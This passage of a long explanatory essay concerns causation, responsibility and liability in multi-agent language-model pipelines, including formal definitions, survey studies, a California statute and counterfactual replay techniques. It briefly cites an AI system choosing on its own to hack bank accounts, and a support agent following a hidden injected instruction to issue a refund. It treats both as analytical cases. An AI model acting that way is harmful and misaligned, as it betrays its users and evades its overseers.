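If two executors delete the same table and each knows that the other has the list, each expects the loss whatever it does, so δ is 0 for both. An executor with a reliable fallback would escape blame for the same reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result. In a well-known case they discuss, Jones poisons Smith of his own accord, but Black would have made him shoot Smith if he hadn't. If Jones had been certain that Black would succeed, his blameworthiness would be 0, even though he caused the death and intended it.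 They reply that nobody is ever quite certain of such things, and that any doubt makes Jones blameworthy to some degree.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, considers it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible in such cases. He requires that the agent had control over its action, that the action caused the outcome, and that the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. He treats the control condition as met whenever an AI system acts through the correct operation of its program. For causation he uses his counterfactual NESS definition. The belief condition is met if, by the agent's own probabilities, some alternative a′ satisfies one of these:

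1. Pr(O if a) > Pr(O if a′). The alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
2. Pr(O if a) = Pr(O if a′), and a was more likely than a′ to cause O. The alternative would have left the outcome just as likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

Each of the two executors meets the second test because it could have avoided being one of the agents that destroyed the records, even though it could not have saved them.

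The order of the tests matters because an agent can sometimes reduce its chance of being a cause of harm by making the harm more likely. Beckers describes an assassin with a switch wired to a bomb. If he leaves it off, the bomb has a 60% chance of exploding, and he would count as a cause if it did. If he turns it on, the bomb is certain to explode, but the chance that he is a cause falls to 40%. Someone who cared only about not being a cause would turn it on. Beckers therefore gives priority to the probability of the harm.

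Beckers defines the degree of responsibility as the sum of the two differences, with the second weighted by α. In the deletion story with one executor, the manager, reviewer and executor are all responsible, since each could have reduced the chance of the loss. Given their actual beliefs, their degrees are 0.01(1 + α), 0.05(1 + α) and 0.01(1 + α), respectively. When two executors are each certain that the other will act, each has degree α. Beckers doesn't specify the value of α, so the definition establishes that the two executors are responsible but not to what degree.

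Friedenberg and Halpern's own answer is group blameworthiness, which falls when coordination would have been difficult. If the fishermen had no common language, even the group would deserve little blame. Two executors in separate context windows might therefore deserve almost no blame under Friedenberg and Halpern's approach but still be responsible under Beckers's. His answer seems better for agents that knew they were destroying live data, since refusing to take part requires no coordination.

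Beckers also objects to using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition for the causal condition. Suppose, in the earlier case of the unused deletion script, that the executor deletes the table only because the maintenance agent did not run the script. Under the modified definition, writing the script and the maintenance agent's inaction are jointly a cause of the loss. The agent that wrote the script would therefore be responsible if it expected the script to run, even though the script played no part in the loss. Counterfactual NESS avoids this result because the script could contribute to a sufficient set only if somebody ran it.

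### The reviewer that said nothing

Suppose the executor acts on any list that nobody rejects within an hour, and the reviewer doesn't respond. Let R be 1 if the reviewer rejects the list and 0 otherwise, so D = P and not R. A rejection would have saved the records, so the reviewer's silence (R = 0) is a but-for cause of the loss.

In a pipeline that waits for explicit approval, the same silence would have blocked the deletion, so it would not be a cause. It would also not be a cause if the executor ignored rejections. If stopping the job required two reviewers to object and neither did, each silence would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

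The difficulty is that many others also did nothing. Suppose an analyst in another department had permission to cancel the job. If the model includes a variable for whether the analyst cancels it, the analyst's inaction is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, and so is the inaction of every other employee with the same permission.

Most of the people who could have cancelled the job are not to blame, because they didn't believe that doing so would prevent harm. An analyst who never saw the list, for example, had no reason to think it would. But suppose the analyst saw the list in a shared channel, recognised the customer table and scrolled on. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat doing nothing as an action, so on their account this analyst is as blameworthy as a reviewer who knew the same facts and could have stopped the job as easily.

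Unlike the analyst, the reviewer had a duty to look, which the company assigned before the run. This duty matters most when neither of them looked. The analyst can then plead ignorance, but the reviewer can't, and the investigator can judge the reviewer by what it would have believed if it had looked. Similarly, common-law systems generally don't impose a duty on a bystander to rescue a stranger, but they do impose one on someone who has taken on the task.

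None of the formulas contains a term for duty. Beckers explicitly excludes responsibility that comes from a role, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship. An investigator has to get the duties from contracts, job descriptions and the instructions given to each agent. Considering duties only at this stage also avoids counting the same duty twice, first in deciding who was a cause and again in deciding who deserves blame or bears liability.

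### How people judge chains of humans and AI systems

Legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so it matters how people without legal training judge these cases. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with participants from Britain and the United States. In every story, hundreds of bank accounts were hacked and millions of dollars were lost. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and how far it could have foreseen the outcome.

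In the first study, a user asked an AI system to "generate money quickly" and the system decided on its own to hack the accounts. On average, the 50 participants rated the system 80 for causality and 78 for blame, compared with 42 and 45 for the user. The next two studies, with about 160 participants each, varied who chose the crime and who carried it out.

| Story | Causality: human / AI | Blame: human / AI | Foreseeability: human / AI |
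|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 81 / 52 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 42 / 69 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 41 / 69 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 84 / 56 | 87 / 57 | 76 / 65 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93 / 27 | 94 / 26 | 81 / 32 |

When one party chose the crime and the other had only asked for money, participants put more blame on the one that chose it, whether human or AI. When one party ordered the crime and the other knowingly carried it out, they blamed the human more in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as having little freedom to refuse orders, whereas a human could have said no. Participants therefore did not simply blame whoever was closest to the damage.

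The fourth study added the system's developer. In one version, the developer had found during testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. The user then ordered the hack. Participants rated the user at 86 for causality, the developer at 78 and the AI system at 54. The difference between the user and the developer was not statistically significant. In the other version, the developer had skipped proper security tests and the user had only asked for money. Adding the developer there significantly lowered the user's ratings but left the system's largely unchanged.

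In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, participants gave the model a causality score of 69, the tool 78 and the user 25. A separate group had given the user 51 when the story described a single system. Splitting a component can change its supplier's Shapley share, and it seems to affect people's causality ratings too. A user's lawyer would therefore have good reason to describe the software in as much detail as possible.

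People might not blame the manager or the executor in the deletion story very much, because the manager resembles the user who only asked for money and the executor resembles the system that followed orders. This is an extrapolation, since the studies all used one deliberate crime and none included a faulty tool or a careless reviewer. The studies are also evidence only of what a juror might think, and they don't establish what anyone deserves.

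### Is there a responsibility gap?

In the figures above, the reviewer's blameworthiness is 0.90 and the manager's is 0.099. If the reviewer is a program that cannot deserve blame, most of the blame seems to belong to nobody.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may follow rules that its maker did not write and its operator can't foresee. Neither has enough control to be fairly blamed, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face the gap.

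One reply is that somebody chose to rely on this automated reviewer. The manager put the chance of losing the customer table at 1% for a single run. If the company runs the same job 500 times with independent errors, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The person who chose the reviewer could therefore have predicted a loss, though not which run would cause it. An investigator can add that choice to the model as a variable and assess it based on what the person believed or should have believed.

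This reply works for known kinds of failure. But if an agent fails in a way that nobody had reason to expect, the probabilities are close to 0 for everyone, and so is the blame. The same is true of a doctor who prescribes a drug with an undiscovered side effect, so this kind of gap is not unique to machines, though machines that learn may make it more common.

Another reply is that blame is only part of what people want after a harm. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are at least four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active responsibility to prevent harm. A company can owe the public an explanation of what its agents did even if nobody in the company was culpable.

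Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants still held the developer causally responsible when the AI system had chosen the crime. But Matthias's claim was about whether blaming people would be fair, and a survey can't settle that, because people might blame a developer who had no real control.

### From cause in fact to liability

A court can order a company to pay without finding anyone morally at fault, as under strict product liability. Negligence is closer to the accounts of blame above. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, a plaintiff claiming negligence must prove that the breach of duty was both the actual and the proximate cause of the injury.

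The analysis illustrates this with an invented company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. The company skips recommended safety tests to save money. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping and injures a pedestrian. The company owed the public a reasonably safe product and breached that duty by not testing it properly. The accident would not have happened without the defective software, so the company's negligence is the actual cause. Road closures are common, so the harm was foreseeable, which establishes proximate cause.

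The reviewer's supplier could face the same sequence of questions. The approval was a but-for cause of the loss, but the supplier is liable in negligence only if it breached a duty to the company, such as a duty to sell a reviewer that reads the query log. The loss must also have been a foreseeable result of that breach. Asking whether the loss was foreseeable is much like asking what the supplier should have believed. The supplier could argue that the company was partly at fault for ignoring the warnings about the lookup tool, and California courts reduce damages in proportion to the fault of others.

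A person's degree of causal responsibility doesn't directly determine how much they must pay. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock, both rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Suzy and Billy each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern point out that under joint and several liability, a standard doctrine in American law, the bottle's owner could still recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money.

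The law may also stop tracing causes back when somebody else intervenes. Chockler and Halpern use an example from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which A drops a lit cigarette near a forest and B deliberately pours oil on the dying flame. Hart and Honoré hold that only B caused the forest fire. In a structural model, A's act is also a cause if B would not have acted without seeing the flame. A company whose agent has done something unexpected might want to compare itself to A and the agent to B.

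### California's bar on pleading autonomy

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." The bill added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

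The legislature acted although California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of the defence succeeding. It did cite an attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

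Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation or other parties' fault. Later amendments made clear that defendants may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case.

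In the deletion story, the reviewer's supplier could not argue in its defense that the reviewer made its own decision. The executor's supplier could still show that its agent only received an approved list, and the company could still blame the reviewer. The statute defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so a lookup tool that runs a fixed database query is probably not covered. The ordinary rules on negligence and defective products would still apply to the tool's maker.

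The hardest cases will probably depend on foreseeability. A developer cannot use its agent's autonomy as a defense, but it may present evidence that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The same facts could support both arguments, so courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

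## How can a run by language-model agents be treated as a structural model?

The equations in the deletion story give one answer for each input, but a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the company had given the same list to the same reviewer again, the reviewer might have rejected it. The reviewer's supplier could then say that the loss was bad luck, and an investigator would need equations that include probabilities to test that claim.

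### Putting the random draw into the equation

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each position, a neural network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a small program called a sampler picks one at random. Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write these two stages as equations:

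- Dᵢ = f_D(Sᵢ₋₁)
- Tᵢ = f_T(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Sᵢ₋₁ is the text so far, Dᵢ is the set of probabilities, Tᵢ is the chosen token and Uᵢ is the sampler's random input. Once Uᵢ has a value, the text determines the token. The equations are therefore ordinary structural equations, with Uᵢ as an exogenous variable.

*Causal Agent Replay*, which Jaineet Shah published in June 2026, represents a run as a series of states, actions and tool results that ends in an outcome score between 0 and 1. The state sₖ is the text from which the agent decides at step k, including its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the messages so far. A whole model call can then be written as a structural equation, aₖ = f(sₖ, uₖ), where aₖ is the action and uₖ stands for all the random inputs to the call. A good trace contains the states, actions and tool results, but rarely the random inputs.

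The Halpern–Pearl definitions require the random draws to be fixed, because a statement about an intervention must be either true or false in a given context. Without fixed draws, "the records would have survived" becomes "the records would have survived with some probability", and none of the three versions of AC2 uses probabilities.

Suppose the reviewer passes a list containing a live table 20% of the time, so that V = 1 if U is below 0.2, and suppose U was 0.13 in the actual run. Suppose also that the order of the tables on the list has no effect on the reviewer. An investigator who doesn't know this sorts the list differently and reruns the pipeline from there many times, with a new U each time. The records survive in 80% of the reruns, so the order looks like a cause of the loss, but they would have survived just as often if the investigator had changed nothing. If U is held at 0.13,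 the reviewer passes the sorted list too and the records are still lost, which shows that the order made no difference.

### Resampling a step

*Causal Agent Replay* offers five interventions at a chosen step:

- draw the agent's action again from the same model in the same state
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the history that the agent sees
- switch to another model from that step on

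Shah bases the attribution method on resampling. The software keeps every step before the chosen one unchanged, samples the chosen step again, and lets the agent continue from there. It repeats this many times. The step's effect is the difference between the rate of bad outcomes in these reruns and the outcome of the original run, reported with a confidence interval.

The later steps also make fresh draws, so the problem with the sorted list recurs. Resampling an irrelevant early step gives the decisive later step another chance to go well, so the early step appears to matter. To correct for this, Shah names the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which is the last point at which resampling could have prevented the failure.

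In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The rule selects the decision, because issuing the refund only carries it out. In the deletion example, the rule would select the reviewer. Resampling the reviewer's step reduces the chance of loss from 1 to 0.2, while resampling the executor's step changes nothing, because the executor always deletes an approved list.

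The executor's call may have made a difference even though it scored zero. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) points out that a step which always does the same thing scores zero however decisive it is, because resampling it never produces a different action. A reviewer that approved every list would also score zero, although forcing it to reject the list would reveal its role. An investigator should therefore check how often resampling changed the action before concluding anything from a score of zero.

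*CausalFlow* (2026) instead tests a step by changing it. A language model proposes several small corrections to the step, the software reruns the later steps after each one, and the step scores 1 if any correction turns the failure into a success. This is closer to the but-for test, which also needs only one alternative that prevents the harm. But if the later steps are sampled again in each rerun, a rerun can succeed by chance. For example, if each rerun has a 0.2 probability of losing the records, three "corrections" to an irrelevant step before the reviewer would save them at least once with probability 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%.

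Resampling one step at a time also gives misleading totals when two steps cause a failure only together. Shah tested this on an artificial run with a known answer. The outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when resampled. Resampling the first step also resamples the second, so the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the second lowers the chance to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, but the two steps together can explain at most 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

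The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging what each step adds across every order in which the steps can be added. Here, the value of a group of steps is the chance of failure when those steps are kept as they were and the software redraws the rest. This chance is 1 when both steps are kept, 0.3 when only one is kept and 0.09 when neither is, so each step's share is ½(0.3 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.3) = 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with a value close to 0 for an irrelevant third step. The estimated total was 0.909, and the exact total is 0.91.

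### Mahale's four-step chain

Shah acknowledges that isolating a step's own contribution would require using the same random draws in the original and altered runs, and leaves this for later work. Mahale works on this problem using a chain small enough to solve by hand, in which each step's action is 0 or 1.

- Step 0 is a coin toss with no effect on anything.
- Step 1 is a retrieval, also a coin toss.
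- Step 2 is another coin toss with no effect.
- Step 3 is a tool call. It copies step 1 if its random draw is below 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome is y = ½a₁ + ½a₃, so the retrieval affects it both directly and through the tool call. In the run under investigation, the four actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so y was 1. The tool call copied the retrieval because its draw was 0.77.

We first consider fresh randomness. If we resample step 0, the retrieval becomes a new coin toss and the tool call usually copies it, so y averages 0.5, an effect of −0.5. Resampling the retrieval itself has the same effect. Resampling step 2 leaves the retrieval at 1 but redraws the tool call, which copies the retrieval 90% of the time. The average of y is then ½ + ½ × 0.9 = 0.95, an effect of −0.05. Resampling the tool call gives the same result.

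If we keep the original draws for every step after the one we resample, changing step 0 or step 2 alters nothing downstream, so both effects are zero. When we resample the retrieval, the tool call copies whatever the retrieval returns because its draw is still 0.77. Half the time the retrieval and the tool call are both 0 and y is 0, so y averages 0.5 and the effect is −0.5.

| Step | Effect with fresh draws | Effect with original draws | Direct effect |
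|---|---|---|---|
| 0: irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2: irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

A step's direct effect comes from resampling that step while forcing every later step to repeat what it did in the original run. With the tool call held at 1, resampling the retrieval gives an average of 0.75. Half of the retrieval's total effect is therefore direct, and half passes through the tool call.

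Mahale proves that with fresh draws, step 0 and the retrieval have equal effects in every run of this chain, so more reruns can never separate them. Keeping the original draws does separate them in this run. But if the tool call's draw had been 0.95, the tool call would have been 0 when the retrieval was 1, and 1 when the retrieval was 0. Either way y would be 0.5, so the retrieval would have an effect of exactly zero even though it is the decisive step. This should happen in 10% of runs, and it happened in 9.74% of 20,000 simulated runs. The fresh-draw effect is also zero in those runs, so neither measure can be used to identify the retrieval as decisive.

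Similarly, the but-for test failed on the late delete call because a second path compensated for the change. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this problem in both cases. If we hold the tool call at 0 and change the retrieval from 1 to 0, y falls from 0.5 to 0, so the retrieval is a cause of the outcome. Mahale's direct effect also holds the tool call at 0 and has a magnitude of 0.25. The overall effect is exactly zero only because the two paths have equal weights, but it would still be misleadingly small if the weights were nearly equal.

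Freezing can make the direct effect depend on behaviour that the agent would seldom produce. In the run in the table, the tool call would have stayed at 1 after a retrieval of 0 only one time in ten. Mahale recommends reporting this probability alongside the effect.

The split between direct and indirect effects also doesn't always give sensible shares. A retrieval might directly support an approval but also lead to an objection from a later check. In Mahale's example of two such opposing paths, the direct effect is −0.10 and the effect through the later step is 0.40, for a total of 0.30, so the later step's share would be 133%. Mahale advises treating the share as undefined whenever the two parts have opposite signs.

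### Two rules, two different questions

Over 60 runs of the chain, Mahale compared Shah's rule with one that selects the step with the largest effect under the original draws. Shah's rule selected the tool call every time, while the other rule selected the retrieval in 52 runs. In the remaining eight, the tool call must have reversed the retrieval, since only then does the tool call have the larger effect.

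Mahale doesn't treat this as an error in Shah's rule, which finds the point at which the outcome became inevitable. In this chain, that point is the tool call. The effect under the original draws shows which step's own action made the difference, usually the retrieval whose output the tool call copied. Shah's rule gives a developer the information needed to decide where to place a last check. For an investigator trying to establish actual causation, the effect under the original draws is closer to what the definitions require, provided that an effect of zero is not taken as proof that a step was not a cause.

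### Why the same draw can give different answers

An investigator who keeps the original draw can work out what would have happened only by also knowing how the sampler uses it. Suppose again that the reviewer passes a bad list 20% of the time, whatever the order of the tables, and that its draw was 0.13. One possible sampler passes the list whenever the draw is below 0.2. Another does the same for the original order but passes a sorted list only when the draw is above 0.8. Both pass 20% of lists in either order, so no experiment on the reviewer's answers could distinguish them. But at a draw of 0.13, the reviewer would have passed the sorted list with the first sampler, whereas with the second it would have rejected the list and saved the records.

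Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) state in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two structural models can give the same probabilities after every intervention and still imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular case.

The second sampler is contrived, but commonly used samplers can also give different results. Inverse-transform sampling lays the options end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and picks the option where a single random number falls. Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate random number for each option from a Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the option's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Both methods pick each option with the correct probability.

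Suppose the reviewer has three options, and a shorter list would have changed their probabilities.

| Reviewer's answer | Actual list | Shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a human | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Pass | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Reject | 0.70 | 0.44 |

With inverse-transform sampling and a draw of 0.15, the reviewer passes the actual list, because "pass" covers the range from 0.10 to 0.30. For the shorter list, the same draw gives "ask a human", whose range now extends to 0.16. The list's length would then be a but-for cause of the approval, even though the shorter list doubles the chance of approval. Gumbel-max sampling rules out such a reversal. An option chosen in the actual run is chosen again in the counterfactual one unless another option's probability has grown by a larger factor, and here the probability of "pass" grew the most. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability.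 They also cite Haugh and Singal's argument that whether it is suitable depends on the application.

Since samplers are software, an engineer can find out which one the company used. Chatzi and colleagues build Gumbel-max sampling into the model and save the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes little memory and lets them reuse the draws exactly. If nobody saved these states, an engineer can use Ravfogel and colleagues' method to sample possible values of the noise that would have produced the observed text, which gives a range of alternative texts instead of a single one. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses noise recovered in this way to rewrite student essays for a different target score while keeping them close to the originals.

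Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, who ends up alone and full of regret. They then changed the captain's name to Maeve and had the model regenerate the rest. The new story diverged after a few words when the model sampled tokens with fresh random draws. When it reused the original draws, the opening stayed almost word for word the same, but Maeve was reunited with a lost love. In a larger test, they replaced one token in each of 4,000 outputs, and the regenerated text was closer to the original on average with reused draws than with fresh ones.

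This sensitivity matters for blame. If changing a name can change a story's ending, changing a column heading might have led the reviewer to reject the list. The heading would then be a but-for cause of the loss, even though it had no tendency to mislead anyone. Repeating the test with fresh draws under both headings would show whether the heading made approval more likely in general. An investigator may therefore need the first test to establish what happened in this run and the second to establish whether anyone could have expected it.

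### What stands in the way of exact replay

Hosted models can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, where the sampler always chooses the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

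The answers differed because the server was also handling other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the most efficient version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A change of hardware or software version can still alter the results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the problem is worst in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different line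 of thought.

For a pipeline with many calls, an investigator can avoid some of this variation by reusing recorded outputs up to the step in question. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repair or Resample?* on 536 failures from three multi-agent systems, all run at temperature zero. Rerunning a task from the start reproduced the same failure 67.97% of the time. Their tool SymTrace, which returns the recorded results until a chosen step and then runs the system live, reproduced it 80.78% of the time. It reproduced only 52.43% of the failures in all three attempts. *Causal Agent Replay* accounts for the variation by reporting how often a replayed action matches the original.

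After an intervention, the texts in the two runs differ, which makes their random draws harder to match. Chatzi and colleagues note that reusing the random seed isn't enough, because a prompt with more or fewer tokens shifts the sequence of draws. Mahale proposes computing each draw from the run's identity and the step number, so that an earlier change can't shift it. An engineer has to build this in before the run starts.

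The same random draw can still produce a different token once the probabilities have changed. If a change in the text moves 18% of the probability to other tokens, the best possible method of matching the two runs would pick the same token 82% of the time. In Mahale's tests on artificial probabilities, inverse-transform sampling with a shared draw picked the same token 63% of the time for a vocabulary of 32 tokens but only 0.4% of the time for one of 100,000. Besides the draw, the best method needs the original probabilities, which have to be stored or recomputed.

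Tools are another obstacle because they act on the world. An investigator can't replay the executor's delete call on the live database, and needs a copy of the database from just before the call. *Causal Agent Replay* has so far used only simulated tools. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets engineers choose which parts of a run to take from the record and which to run live with new code. But recorded replies cover only the requests the agent made, so *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) requires a rule for requests with no recorded answer. For example, if the planner asks the lookup tool about a different table after an intervention, someone has to decide what the tool would have returned.

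A replay can reproduce a run's printed outputs and test results but not its database changes. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without calling the language model again. With the original settings, 42 runs matched in their printed outputs, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the difference came from harmless text such as the expiry times of login credentials. But in four cases, the databases differed even though the printed outputs and test results were the same.

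In another run, two reconstructions had matched on every check, and both gave the same reply to the same password reset request. The request still left different data in each, because the app's random number generator was in a different state. This difference might not matter for the customer table, but it would if a later agent used the reset code.

### Doing without the draw

The approach in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) does not need the draws. Standard structural models assume that a variable's inputs determine its value, and that the actual events settle what would have happened under each intervention. Beckers considers both assumptions unrealistic and drops them, so an equation may give a set of possible values. The reviewer's equation would give V ∈ {0, 1} if the list contains a live table, without specifying what decides between the two values.

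A variable keeps its actual value if an intervention leaves all its inputs unchanged, but it may take any value that its equation allows if any input changes. So if an irrelevant earlier step had gone differently and the reviewer had still received the same list, it would still have approved. The investigator can conclude this without knowing the draw or the sampler.

In this framework, an outcome counterfactually depends on an event if the outcome might have been different had the event been different. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defines an event as an actual cause if the outcome counterfactually depends on it in the model or in a structural simplification of the model. The investigator simplifies a model by deleting direct links between variables, but may delete a link only if no route between the two variables remains afterwards. A variable that loses an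 input can take any value it could have taken for at least one value of that input.

In the example of the late delete call, T1 and T2 record which executor's call removed the table, and the loss is H = T1 or T2. If we delete the link from T2 to H, H is 1 when T1 is 1 and can be either 0 or 1 when T1 is 0. Without executor 1's call, T1 would have been 0 and the records might have survived, so that call is a cause. Cancelling executor 2's call leaves T2 at 0, its actual value, so nothing after T2 changes in any simplification and that call is not a cause. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition leads to the same conclusions, but it has to hold T2 at 0 to reach them.

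Beckers justifies the definition by arguing that causal claims are for communicating and learning the structure of a model. The simplifications are models that an investigator cannot quite rule out on the evidence. The framework also suits the evidence from hosted models. Under determinism, different results from the same experiment in the same context mean that somebody made a mistake or missed a variable. Thinking Machines found the missing variable, server load, but an investigator looking at a customer's trace would normally have no record of it.

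The word "might" is the definition's weak point for agents, because a change that gave the reviewer a one-in-a-million chance of rejecting the list would count just as much as one that made rejection almost certain. The problem is worse when an agent works from its whole message history, since changing any earlier message changes the input to every later call. Each of those calls could then return any of its possible outputs, and the loss would depend on nearly every message in the run. The definition is more useful where subagents receive only a short list or summary, because most earlier changes never reach them. Beckers plans a version with probabilities, which could distinguish changes that made the loss more likely from those that left its chance at 20%.

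## How hard are causes and degrees of responsibility to compute?

If investigators have an exact equation for every step of a run and know all the random draws, they can find the but-for causes quickly by changing one step at a time and seeing what follows. The Halpern–Pearl definitions require more work because investigators also have to find the right set of other variables to hold fixed. With n other variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets.

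### Finding evidence and checking it

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the worst-case work grows as the problem gets larger. A problem is in the class NP if, given the right evidence, anyone can check a "yes" answer quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For the late delete call, the evidence is the witness set containing only T2, which lets an investigator confirm in a few lines that executor 1's call was a cause. A problem is in the class co-NP if anyone can check a "no" answer quickly given the right evidence, such as a counterexample.

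An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a method that solves all cases of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The class Σ₂ᴾ is one level higher. Even checking the evidence can require a search, just as checking a chess player's claim that a move works against every reply can require searching through the replies.

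Questions that combine an NP part with a co-NP part form the class D₁ᴾ. For example, to show that the largest group of mutual acquaintances at a party has exactly ten members, one must show that a group of ten exists (the NP part) and that no group of eleven does (the co-NP part). D₂ᴾ is the counterpart of D₁ᴾ one level higher.

*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) reports Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz's results for the original definition and proves those for the updated one. Halpern proved the results for the modified definition.

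| Definition | Is this one variable a cause? | Is this set of variables a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original, binary variables | NP-complete | Does not arise |
| Original, variables with more values | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Does not arise |
| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

The last column does not arise for the original definition because its causes always consist of a single variable.

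### Where the difficulty comes from

All three definitions require the investigator to search for a witness set that works. The two older ones also require a search through every combination of restored variables to check part (b). If the candidate cause consists of several events, checking that it is minimal (AC3) requires another search.

The modified definition is one level easier than the updated one because it has no part (b). When the candidate cause is a single variable, AC3 holds automatically, so only the search for a witness set remains. For the original definition, Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that binary variables make the search in part (b) unnecessary. Binary variables don't help with the updated definition, whose stricter part (b) also covers every subset of the witness set.

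Halpern's proof for the modified definition shows why finding a witness set is hard. Suppose a switch is off, and several agents are off because they copy it. The records survive only if the switch is on and the agents' settings satisfy some rule. To test whether the switch being off caused the loss, an investigator turns it on while holding some agents at "off", and the rest turn on with it. The investigator can produce any combination of settings by choosing which agents to hold, so the switch being off is a cause if and only if at least one combination satisfies the rule.

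If there are two agents and exactly one must be on, freezing either of them works. With 40 agents and a complicated rule, there are about a trillion combinations. Deciding whether any combination satisfies a rule made of "and", "or" and "not" is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is NP-complete.

These are worst cases, and a real pipeline may be much easier to analyze. Under the modified definition, freezing a variable that the candidate can't affect changes nothing, so for a single-variable candidate only the variables between it and the outcome matter. In the original deletion story, only the planner's list and the delete call lie between the lookup and the loss, so there are four possible witness sets. Limiting the size of the witness set also keeps the search manageable, but the investigator may miss a cause.

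### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Computing a degree of responsibility takes only a few more questions than deciding whether something was a cause. In a model with 40 variables, Chockler and Halpern's degree can only be 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/40. The investigator can ask whether the degree is at least 1/20 and then keep halving the list of remaining values, so six questions are enough.

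Aleksandrowicz and colleagues prove that the number of questions needed grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. Each question is about as hard as deciding causation under the same definition. Under the original definition, that is in NP for binary variables and in Σ₂ᴾ otherwise. Under the updated definition, it is in Σ₂ᴾ for single-variable causes and in D₂ᴾ for larger ones. The same halving works for single-variable causes under the modified definition, where each question is in NP because a small enough witness set is sufficient evidence.

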